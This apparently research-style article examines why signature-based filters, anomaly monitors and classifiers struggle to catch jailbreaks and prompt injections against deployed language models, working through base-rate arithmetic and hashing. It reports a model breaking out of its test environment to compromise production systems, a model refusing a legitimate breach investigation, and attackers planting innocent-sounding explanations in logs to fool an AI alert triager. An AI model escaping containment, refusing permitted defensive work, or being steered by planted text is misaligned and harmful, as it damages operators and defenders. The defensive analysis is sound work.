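# Limits of signature-based filtering for catching adversarial prompts against deployed language models

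## How prompts and responses are screened for misuse

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. It is deployed when a company, called its operator, offers it to the public through a product such as ChatGPT or to other companies' software through a programming interface (an API). Operators forbid some uses, such as fraud, malware and help with weapons. They train their models to refuse such requests, but training does not stop all of them, so operators also run separate software that examines users' prompts and the model's responses.

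Signature-based filtering stores patterns of known attacks and compares each new message with them. Antivirus programs have worked this way since the 1980s, with mixed results. Operators of language models combine it with monitors that flag unusual behaviour and classifiers that learn from examples. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate checks on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models, the most capable ones available. How much these checks can stop depends on how each technique fails and who is trying to get past it.

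### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial prompt is any input written to make a model do what its operator forbids. In a jailbreak, the writer is the user, who wants content or help that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, the writer is a third party who plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, calls such planted instructions "indirect" injection and a user's attempt to override the developer's or operator's instructions "direct" injection. Since the attacker in a direct injection is the user, as in a jailbreak, it makes sense to reserve "prompt injection" for planted instructions.

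Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a page that contains planted adversarial instructions has typed nothing suspicious. A check that reads only the user's words will pass the request, and suspending the user's account would punish the wrong person.

Some jailbreaks are far more useful to an attacker than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that works reliably on the great majority of forbidden questions in a domain. The study is concerned with novices attempting a complicated scientific process, who need many detailed answers and cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. A jailbreak that works only once, on one question, is of little use to them.

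### The path of one request

A user whose program has frozen might ask a chatbot the harmless question of how to kill a process, which is the ordinary phrase for forcing a program to stop.

An input check reads the prompt before the model answers. On ChatGPT, automated tools scan prompts, uploaded files and the model's replies, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A detector's positive decision is called a flag, and the operator decides what to do about it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a freely downloadable prompt classifier, lists the options: allow the prompt, block it, route it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it, or escalate it to a human. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reduces the choice to block, allow or escalate, where escalation passes the prompt to a slower and more expensive detector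 (an arrangement called a cascade). Some responses are milder. OpenAI may only warn the user. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that its model Claude reads along with the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company stops Claude from answering altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

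Next the model answers or refuses. If the task involves reading documents or web pages, any planted instructions enter at this stage, so the input check has to cover that material too. *Enmo Safety* (2026), a small set of checks that works from outside the model, applies its rules to both the prompt and the document. It then wraps the document in tags and adds an instruction to treat the contents as data.

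An output check examines what the model produces. This is simple for images. *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes how OpenAI's image generator withholds the finished image until a monitor has examined it. Text is harder to check because chatbots display an answer while they are still producing it. Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that estimates, at every token (a word or a fragment of one), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set level. The cutoff has to be immediate, or harmful text can still reach the user. When they invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with cash prizes for universal jailbreaks, one report at first seemed to qualify for a prize. The cause turned out to be an engineering error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

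Screening both prompts and responses takes more computation than screening only one, but each check can catch misuse that the other misses. A strange prompt may conceal its purpose while the response is plainly harmful. A user may also ask for a response so disguised that nobody could understand it without the prompt. Sharma and colleagues train their input classifier to block such requests.

After the laptop's owner gets an answer, the exchange may stay in a log, and a person may read it if a detector has flagged it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who review the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, refer the case for closer investigation, or find a violation. User reports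 can also lead to a review, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

Penalties at this stage apply to accounts. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI may add monitoring, move an account to stricter blocking, remove its access to the model's most advanced biological or cybersecurity abilities, or suspend or ban it. Banned users can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible danger to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

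Many requests reach the model through another company's app, under the account of the app's developer. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier for each end user, so that a penalty can apply to one person without affecting the app's other customers. Anthropic offers the same, and its *API safeguards tools* also advises developers to warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders themselves.

A block has to happen within moments, usually based on one conversation, and a mistaken one immediately disrupts a legitimate user's work. Reviewers can take longer and draw on weeks of history, but review takes staff hours, and the attacker may already have the answer by then.

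### Signatures, anomaly monitors and learned classifiers

A signature is a stored pattern of a known attack. It may be a text rule, a reference example or a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file. A text rule that looks for the word "kill" will wrongly match the question about the frozen laptop. *Enmo Safety*, which is about 200 lines of code, combines patterns for jailbreak phrasing and for ten categories of harm into a risk score from 0 to 4. To avoid false matches, it lowers the score when the text contains an innocent phrase that its developers anticipated, such as "kill a process", unless a jailbreak pattern has also matched.

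Signature-based filtering comes from early antivirus scanners. In the late 1980s, analysts disassembled captured viruses, picked a string of bytes from each, and sent the strings to customers, whose scanners searched every file for them. Operators of language models still use similar methods when the forbidden content is fixed. For example, Anthropic compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse images.

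An anomaly monitor models normal traffic and flags departures from it, so it needs no sample of the attack. The idea goes back to a general model of intrusion detection published in 1987 by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who assumed that someone who breaks into a computer, or abuses legitimate access to it, will use it abnormally. Denning's system keeps a statistical profile of each user's past behaviour. It matches each new audit record, such as a log entry for a login or a command, against the right profile, updates the profile where necessary and reports any anomaly. The design does not depend on the type of computer, the weakness exploited or the kind of intrusion, and many later systems followed it. Today, Anthropic compares signs such as sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical usage.

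Suppose a bakery uses a chatbot to translate a few menus a week, then opens branches in four countries and sends nine hundred requests in one night. A monitor designed to detect abnormal traffic would correctly flag the account, even though the requests are harmless.

A learned classifier is a model that developers train on examples labelled harmful or harmless so that it can score how likely new text is to be harmful. A good classifier gives a low score to a question about why baking soda fizzes in vinegar, even if that exact sentence never appeared in training, because the training data included many similar questions labelled harmless. Sharma and colleagues ensured this coverage by listing permitted categories, such as explaining the properties of household chemicals, alongside forbidden ones.

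OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to use hash matching to find abuse images that investigators have already catalogued, and classifiers to find new ones. OpenAI itself uses classifiers, hash matching and blocklists, along with reasoning models that work through a policy question before they answer.

### Counting a detector's errors

Every detector misses some attacks and flags some harmless requests. The counts below come from an imaginary test on 1,000 requests, where the testers know which ones are attacks.

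| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are real misuse, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The first two are calculated from the columns of the table, but precision is calculated from the top row, so it depends on how common misuse is in the traffic. In this test, one request in ten is misuse, far more than an operator would expect in practice.

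Most detectors produce a score and flag anything above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. If a lower threshold in the imaginary test caught 90 of the attacks but also flagged 90 harmless requests, the true-positive rate would rise to 90%, the false-positive rate would double to 10%, and precision would fall to 50%. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves the choice to the application because different thresholds on the same scores may suit a consumer chatbot and a research environment.

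Outside a test, nobody can count all of a filter's errors. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. Reversals were about 0.1% of bans, but that is not an error rate, because most banned users never appealed, some bans were for breaches of terms of service or for use from unsupported regions, and the figures omit misuse that no detector flagged. Error rates therefore have to come from tests with known answers, and their reliability depends on which attacks the testers thought to include.

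### What carries over from network and malware defence

An intrusion detector on an office network and a misuse filter on a language model face much the same situation. Both handle a large volume of traffic, nearly all of it harmless. Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens without using too much computing power or acting against too many innocent requests. Both also face a few adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to what the detector does. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* notes that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. These conditions depend little on what the traffic contains, and the arithmetic of false alarms is the same for prompts as for network packets, so decades of measurements on intrusion detectors are useful for understanding misuse filters.

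Stored patterns will probably do worse on prompts than they did on files. A network packet has to follow a published protocol, and a virus has to contain instructions that a processor can execute, so a defender has something fixed to look for. Adversarial prompts have no fixed form. People can reword a request, translate it or spread it over several messages, and a capable model will still understand it. Whether a request is misuse also depends heavily on its purpose. A thief and the engineer who has to repair a software flaw may ask about it in identical words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the new model's safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

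In other ways the operator of a language model is better placed than an antivirus company ever was. A virus writer can buy the antivirus product and test new code against it in private until the code passes. The detectors around a deployed model sit on the operator's own servers, so each trial passes under the operator's eyes, from an account that the operator can close. The operator also has every prompt and every answer in readable form, where a network monitor often has only encrypted traffic. (All of this falls away with models that anyone can download and run at home.)

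Under some arrangements, an operator's software can check all of a customer's traffic while its employees may be unable to read any of it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes contracts with some business customers in which the company promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing. Automated checks still run on that traffic, but until now they have judged each interaction separately. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that would look for patterns across interactions without letting its staff read them. Anthropic initially required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, starting in June 2026, with human access only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag. Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*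 announced an alternative in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage and flags go to the customer's staff.

Account controls also have a gap when someone uses stolen credentials, because the account an operator would suspend has a clean history and an innocent owner. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse involved business customers' stolen credentials.

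## Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

The hypothetical detector in the table above had a precision of 64% in a test where one request in ten was misuse. If an operator installs it on a service where only one request in 10,000 is misuse, it still catches 80% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless requests, but its precision drops to about 0.16%. It now makes about 625 mistaken flags for each correct one.

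Only the base rate, the share of traffic that is misuse, changed. A low base rate is a problem for signatures, anomaly monitors and learned classifiers alike, because harmless requests outnumber attacks so heavily that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Testers can measure how often attacks lead to flags. Someone looking at a flag needs to know how often flags come from attacks, and Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, converts one into the other. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Flagged attacks make up *b* × *t* of all traffic, and flagged harmless requests make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives:

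precision = (*b* × *t*) ÷ (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For the detector above, that is 0.00008 ÷ (0.00008 + 0.049995), or 0.16%.

When misuse is rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so precision reaches 50% roughly where the false-positive rate *f* equals the base rate *b* times the true-positive rate *t*. Even a detector that catches every attack therefore needs a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate before half of its flags are correct.

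The rule is simpler when stated in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a request is misuse by *t* ÷ *f*, which is 16 for this detector. In the test, the odds started at one to nine, so a flag raised them to 16 to nine, and most flagged requests were misuse. If the odds start at one to 9,999, a flag raises them only to 16 to 9,999, and nearly all flags are false alarms.

Most people underestimate how many alarms will be false when the thing being detected is rare. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy ones. The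 base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive test. Axelsson admits that the result surprised him too.

### Axelsson's office network

Axelsson applied the rule to a small office with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that its computers wrote about a million audit records a day, that intruders made at most two attempts a day, and that each attempt left traces in about ten records. Twenty records in a million gives a base rate of 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

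In this office, a detector that never misses an intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 would flag the 20 records that intruders left and about 10 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 67%. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions, precision would fall to 58%. If it caught every intrusion but wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%, and Axelsson writes that no one will care about the alarm at that point.

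Missing three intrusions in ten lowered the detector's precision by nine percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in false alarms eliminated nearly all of it. Axelsson therefore calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection.

In an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) doubted that even stored patterns could get down to one false alarm in 100,000 while still catching at least half of all intrusions, although many people considered them the detectors least prone to false alarms. Whoever writes a pattern has to be sure that no harmless activity will ever match it, including activity that does not exist yet. Loosening the pattern to catch more variations of an attack makes an accidental match more likely. Axelsson had seen commercial products with improvised patterns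 that he expected to misfire on new kinds of traffic.

Axelsson chose his numbers because they seemed reasonable, and he called for measurements to replace them. He also considered the objection that an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may leave traces for days, which gives an anomaly monitor much more to work with than one isolated event. He replied that many attacks end before a defender has watched the intruder for long. He did not expect the base rate to rise enough to help, because faster computers would write more records without attracting proportionately more intruders. If intrusions ever made up about 30% of activity, they would be a more serious problem for the office than false alarms.

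### Ten million conversations a day

The same calculation works for a language model. Suppose a hypothetical service has ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of one in 100,000. Its detector catches 90 of the 100.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
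| 1 in 111,000 | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

A false-positive rate of 1%, which would look respectable in many published tests, would produce 100,000 false flags a day here. If each flag took five minutes to review, the operator would need more than a thousand reviewers working eight-hour days. At 0.05%, roughly the share of production traffic that one of Anthropic's layered systems flags, the operator would still need about 53 reviewers, who together would find 90 harmful conversations a day.

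These flags are useful evidence of misuse. With a 90% true-positive rate and a 0.05% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 1,800, but misuse is so rare that a flagged conversation is still probably harmless.

Accuracy is a useless measure at this base rate, because a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99.999% of conversations correctly. An operator also learns little from finding that nearly all unflagged conversations are harmless, because nearly all conversations are harmless anyway.

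Small tests cannot establish the false-positive rates that matter here. If a detector makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which on this service would mean 30,000 false flags a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 111,000, a tester would need to run the detector on about 333,000 harmless prompts, drawn from the traffic it will face, and get no false flags.

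The base rate of misuse also depends on what the operator counts. It may be much higher among accounts, or among accounts with several flags, than among single conversations. It also varies by subject. Questions about growing a dangerous pathogen surely include a larger share of misuse than questions about holiday plans, although most people who ask about pathogens may be students and scientists.

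### How rare is misuse in practice?

The 100 harmful conversations in the illustration are a guess, and published figures do little to replace it because operators mostly count what they found and acted on. OpenAI, for example, publishes the number of reports it sends to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that collects reports of online child abuse. It may send several reports about one user or one image, and the total includes follow-up reports that add information on serious cases. Dividing this total, or Anthropic's count of banned accounts, by the number of conversations would not give a base rate.

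Better detection can also raise such counts when the amount of abuse stays the same. ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety software, gives this warning in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) about child-protection hotline statistics, which reflect how much companies detect and report. It says a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing.

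Safety tests are also a poor guide to how common misuse is, because testers deliberately fill them with difficult prompts. When OpenAI published results for ChatGPT Images 2.0, it cautioned that the figures did not reflect how often such prompts occur in production.

On some services misuse may not be rare. In January 2026, *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated from a sample that Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them of children. This rate of about 190 images a minute followed the launch of a feature that let users edit a picture with one click. The estimate counts images, not all of which necessarily broke the operator's rules, but it is hard to reconcile with a base rate of one in 100,000. A product's design can evidently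 change the base rate greatly within days.

An operator could measure its own base rate of misuse by having people read a random sample of conversations. But if misuse occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A usable estimate would need many times that number, and reading them would intrude on many people who had done nothing wrong. Using a detector to pick the sample requires less reading but leaves out whatever the detector misses.

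Uncertainty about the base rate makes precision uncertain too. With the 0.05% false-positive rate from the table, ten times as much misuse would raise precision from 1.8% to about 15%, and a tenth as much would lower it to about 0.2%. An operator that does not know its base rate to within a factor of ten cannot predict from a laboratory test whether its reviewers will find one real case in seven flags or one in several hundred.

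### OpenAI's image classifier on live traffic

Precision on real traffic is also a main subject of the model card that OpenAI published on 16 November 2026 for a newly released classifier. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model. This classifier, announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, detects images of child sexual abuse that nobody has catalogued before. The card has a section on precision in "online evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). According to ROOST, which connected the classifier to its own review software, OpenAI explains there why precision on a held-out test set, meaning labelled images kept out of training, can be very different from precision on real-world traffic.

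Much of the gap between a classifier's precision in testing and in deployment comes from the difference in how common abusive images are. Testers need plenty of abusive images to measure how many the classifier catches, so a test set contains a far larger share of them than ordinary uploads do. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Its precision is 99.9% on a test set that is half abusive, but about 8% on uploads where one image in 10,000 is abusive. Real uploads may also include kinds of harmless pictures that the testers never collected, which would lower precision further.

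OpenAI therefore also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number that contain child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and that its flags would be about twice as likely to be correct. The second estimate follows from the first, because getting the same number of correct flags from 52% as many flags makes each one 1.9 times as likely to be correct. Neither estimate gives the precision itself, which could have doubled from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

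Companies that tried the classifier early reported more direct figures. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures are not comparable, because confirming a flag is different from banning a user, fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags, and the two companies' users may also differ. Even at fal, more than a quarter of the high-confidence flags were not confirmed, which helps to explain why, according to ROOST, an organisation can use the classifier only if it has a way to review what the classifier flags.

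An average can hide large differences between groups of people. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main signal of OpenAI's classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images of Black children and 10% to 16% of the others. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is at least twice as likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap. Other makers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their products do better, and organisations that use them must set thresholds and plan review staffing without knowing how often they err.

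### What false alarms cost

False alarms take up reviewers' time, and a long run of them makes reviewers trust the next alarm less. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate an alarm system that was wrong half the time. He had no experiments from computer security to test this, but research on people who run power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships suggested that he had been too generous. It indicated that by the time half of the alarms are false, most operators have lost faith in the device and treat every alarm with extreme scepticism. Burglars have exploited the same weakness. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it go off for no reason.

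A detector can therefore catch most attacks and still be almost useless to the analysts who read its alerts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this by counting how many attacks each detector found before reaching a fixed daily limit on false alarms. He simulated the computer logs of a large cloud company with 200 staff, 415,040 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. A set of 29 signatures found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day, about one for every 90 events. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, it found 1%. Methods that combined weak signals about the same person or machine made far better use of the analysts' time. Even with these methods, a company ten times the size would find only half as many of its attacks within the same limit.

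Canale also tested an obvious remedy, having a language model read the alerts first. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close the alert if it was at least 70% confident that nothing was wrong. It removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also discarded between 31% and 44% of the real attacks it saw, so no alert about them reached an analyst. Attackers could make this worse by writing an innocent-sounding explanation into any log field they controlled. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, did not fix the problem. When Canale trained a small open model this way, the model closed more alerts about unfamiliar types of attack in all six training runs.

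The model did much better when fixed rules limited which alerts it could dismiss. In Canale's final design, the most serious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can dismiss one of the others only if its confidence is at least 90%. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the system found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks that the rules left to it. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of attacks and the model dismissed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning it.

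The simulation makes all of these methods look better than they are, because every part of the simulated company keeps complete logs that fit together. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the staged attacks within budget only once. The study concerns network events, not prompts, but an operator's reviewers have the same limited attention. An operator that uses a language model to shorten their queue should count how many real cases the model discards along with the false alarms.

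If a flag automatically blocks a request, a false alarm harms the user. Security specialists are especially exposed because their requests can look just like an attacker's. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, describes a case from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model, whose safeguards its testers had deliberately removed, broke out of its test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate the breach, the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Talos argues that most organisations could not have switched so quickly, and advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

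Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, likewise complains of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power. Both she and Talos speak for people the safeguards inconvenience. One well-documented refusal shows that a false alarm can do damage at the worst possible moment, but not how often such refusals happen.

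Some refusals come from the model rather than a separate filter. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) blame safety training, which they think does not distinguish between subject areas or degrees of potential harm. An investigator working during an incident usually cannot tell whether the model or a filter refused the request, and is blocked either way. An operator needs to know which one did, because adjusting a filter's threshold will not change what the model has learned to refuse. A filter also cannot simply let through anyone who claims to be doing authorised work, since an attacker can make the same claim.

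### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A detector with low precision can still be useful. Axelsson's officer had to investigate every alarm personally, but software can investigate most flags on a language model with some extra computation. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents a model that classifies text according to a written policy, describes how OpenAI does this in its own systems. Small, fast classifiers flag content, and a slower reasoning model then assesses it, sometimes without delaying the conversation.

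In the imaginary service with a 0.05% false-positive rate, the detector sends 5,090 of the ten million daily conversations to a second model, and 90 of those are harmful. If the second model confirms 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, 81 harmful and about 50 harmless conversations remain, and precision rises from 1.8% to 62%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the second model resemble harmful ones closely enough for the detector to flag them, and the second model may well flag them too. If it wrongly confirms 20% of them, about 1,000 remain and precision is only 7.5%. Either way, the second check misses nine of the 90 attacks that the detector caught, a milder version of what happened in Canale's tests.

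Even without a second check, an operator may reasonably accept many mistaken blocks to prevent one very bad outcome. At 1.8% precision, there are about 56 false flags for each correct one, so blocking every flagged conversation is worthwhile if stopping one harmful conversation does more good than 56 mistaken blocks do harm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, there are about 1,100 false flags for each correct one. Either number seems acceptable for stopping a request that could help someone cause mass deaths, but preventing 56 people from finishing their work is probably too much harm to justify stopping one request for spam.

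By this reasoning, a filter's only benefit is the harm it prevents. A blocked user may try again until a request gets through, or may turn to another model. Talos notes that attackers often need no jailbreak, because they can choose a downloadable model that does not refuse them. In that case the filter still produces false alarms but prevents little harm. The reasoning also depends on a mistaken block being a minor nuisance, which was not true for Hugging Face. The case for tolerating false alarms is therefore much stronger for biological weapons, where few legitimate users urgently need the forbidden details, than for cybersecurity, where the person asking may be trying to stop an attack in progress.

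The operator's response to a flag matters as much as the number of flags. If each of the 5,090 flagged conversations came from a different account, banning those accounts would punish about 5,000 innocent people a day to remove 90 offenders. Having a second model read the flagged conversations instead would add about one extra check for every 2,000 conversations on the service.

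## Matching prompts against known attacks

Axelsson doubted that stored patterns could catch half of all intrusions while raising only one false alarm per 100,000 records. The detection and false alarm rates both depend on how strictly a pattern has to match. A pattern that matches only exact copies of an attack almost never flags harmless text, but loosening it to catch variations makes it also flag harmless text that resembles them.

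For example, a school might let its homework chatbot discuss *Macbeth* but not write pupils' essays. It might store a single forbidden request, "Write my essay on Macbeth".

### Hashes

The strictest way to match that request is by exact hash. The school's software hashes each new prompt with a function such as SHA-256 and looks up the result in a table, which takes microseconds however many requests the table holds. Changing a single character of the input produces a completely different hash, so a pupil can get past the filter by adding "please". Harmless prompts practically never match unless someone has put them in the table.

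Exact hashes are good at finding copies that people have overlooked. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, which presents a small classifier for prompt injections, Corll (2026) hashed the training and test prompts and found that 18.6% of the test prompts in one dataset had leaked from the training data. A classifier could have scored well on those prompts by memorizing them.

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to a picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to eight by eight grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average. Two pictures match if only a few of the 64 values differ. Resizing a photograph or saving it at lower quality changes few of these values but would completely change an exact hash. Searching for near matches takes more computation than looking up an exact one. Unrelated pictures with a similar arrangement of light and dark can also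 match, so the operator has to choose how many differences to allow.

Companies use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, to find copies of known abuse images. This works because the picture itself is forbidden, the same pictures circulate for years, and anyone who shares one wants it to stay recognisable. A prompt is only a means of getting an answer, so its sender can change every word if the new wording gets the same answer.

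Fuzzy hashes do a similar job for text and program files. A program called ssdeep cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on its contents, hashes each piece, and scores two files from 0 to 100 by how well the results agree. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026), in *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, applied it to 8.4 million malware signatures that people had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only about 94,400 were distinct. The others were copies, some with changed names or comments. Fuzzy matching errs in both directions, though. On a test that included deliberate look-alikes, the best threshold reached an F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

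### Text rules

A text rule checks a prompt only for the words it specifies. The rule in *AIP008 — known-jailbreak-pattern*, from the prompt-checking program aiproof, is a list of lower-case phrases, and a prompt matches if it contains any of them. A regular expression adds wildcards, so one pattern can cover several wordings.

If the school's rule blocks the phrase "write my essay on Macbeth", it works with or without "please", but it misses a request for an essay on *Hamlet* and the rewording "write my Macbeth essay". Blocking the single word "essay" is too broad, because it also stops pupils who ask when their essay is due. A regular expression that looks for "write" followed within three words by "essay" does better than either. It still misses "do my English homework", and it blocks "How do I write a good essay?", which the chatbot is meant to answer.

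Checking text against a long list of phrases takes little computation. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the phrases in a single pass, so its running time depends on the length of the page and hardly at all on the length of the list. Collecting the data took about four weeks with fifty parallel processes.

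This search met Axelsson's standard for false alarms. It matched 20,350 pages, and Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of them. The other 10,674 matches were in harmless text such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection, which amounts to one false alarm per 112,000 pages searched. Precision was 48%, even though only about one page in 124,000 contained a confirmed injection. A chatbot's users probably mention instructions and prompts far more often than the average web page does, so the same list would raise false alarms more often on their messages. No one knows how many injections the phrases missed, so the other half of Axelsson's doubt remains.

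Phrase lists work as well as they do because attackers copy one another. Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 injections, from this search and two smaller sources, into 363 templates whose members differ by only a few words. Fifty-four templates covered 95% of the injections, and the most common appeared 3,504 times. However, the sample was selected using the phrase list, so it could not have included injections with entirely new wording.

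Jailbreaks also spread by copying. According to *Do Anything Now* (2023), people first shared them mainly on the chat service Discord and the forum Reddit, and from September 2023 mainly on websites that collect prompts. Twenty-eight accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, each spreading nine on average across several places. Many copies are easy to recognise. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark that draws on two such collections, treated a jailbreak in one as a copy from the other if the first 150 characters matched. These findings don't show how many people send a published jailbreak unchanged, but a filter should at least catch those copies, because they are the easiest to match.

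### Text rules and learned detectors on the same prompts

Testers need labelled prompts to count the attacks a phrase list misses. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran a set of hand-written rules and seven learned detectors on 3,918 prompts, of which 2,070 were injections. The rules flagged no harmless prompts but caught only 3.5% of the attacks. A freely available classifier from ProtectAI caught 86%.

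The rules did much worse on the harmless prompts most likely to cause false alarms, flagging 22.9% of 1,472 prompts that discuss security, prompt design and similar subjects. ProtectAI's classifier, which caught over twenty times as many attacks, flagged 21.6%. Three detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves flagged 38% to 47%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) contrasts precise rules with classifiers that wrongly flag questions about attacks, but in this test both wrongly flagged such questions.

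The rules flagged none of the 1,848 harmless prompts, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 0.16%. Shire and Kim wrote the rules as a simple baseline and never adjusted them, and a maintained set would surely catch more than 3.5% of attacks.

Corll reports a smaller gap in the same direction. On a test of 524 prompts, 75 hand-written patterns caught 14.1% of the attacks and the small classifier caught 96%. Both took less than a millisecond per prompt, so speed was no reason to prefer the patterns. The patterns' reported precision of 99.2% cannot be right as stated. Catching 14.1% of the test's 248 attacks means catching 35, so precision would be 100% with no false alarms and 97% with one. Corll also built both detectors, so someone else needs to repeat the test. Even so, two separate tests found that hand-written rules missed more than 85% of attacks.

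### Combined rules: Snort and YARA

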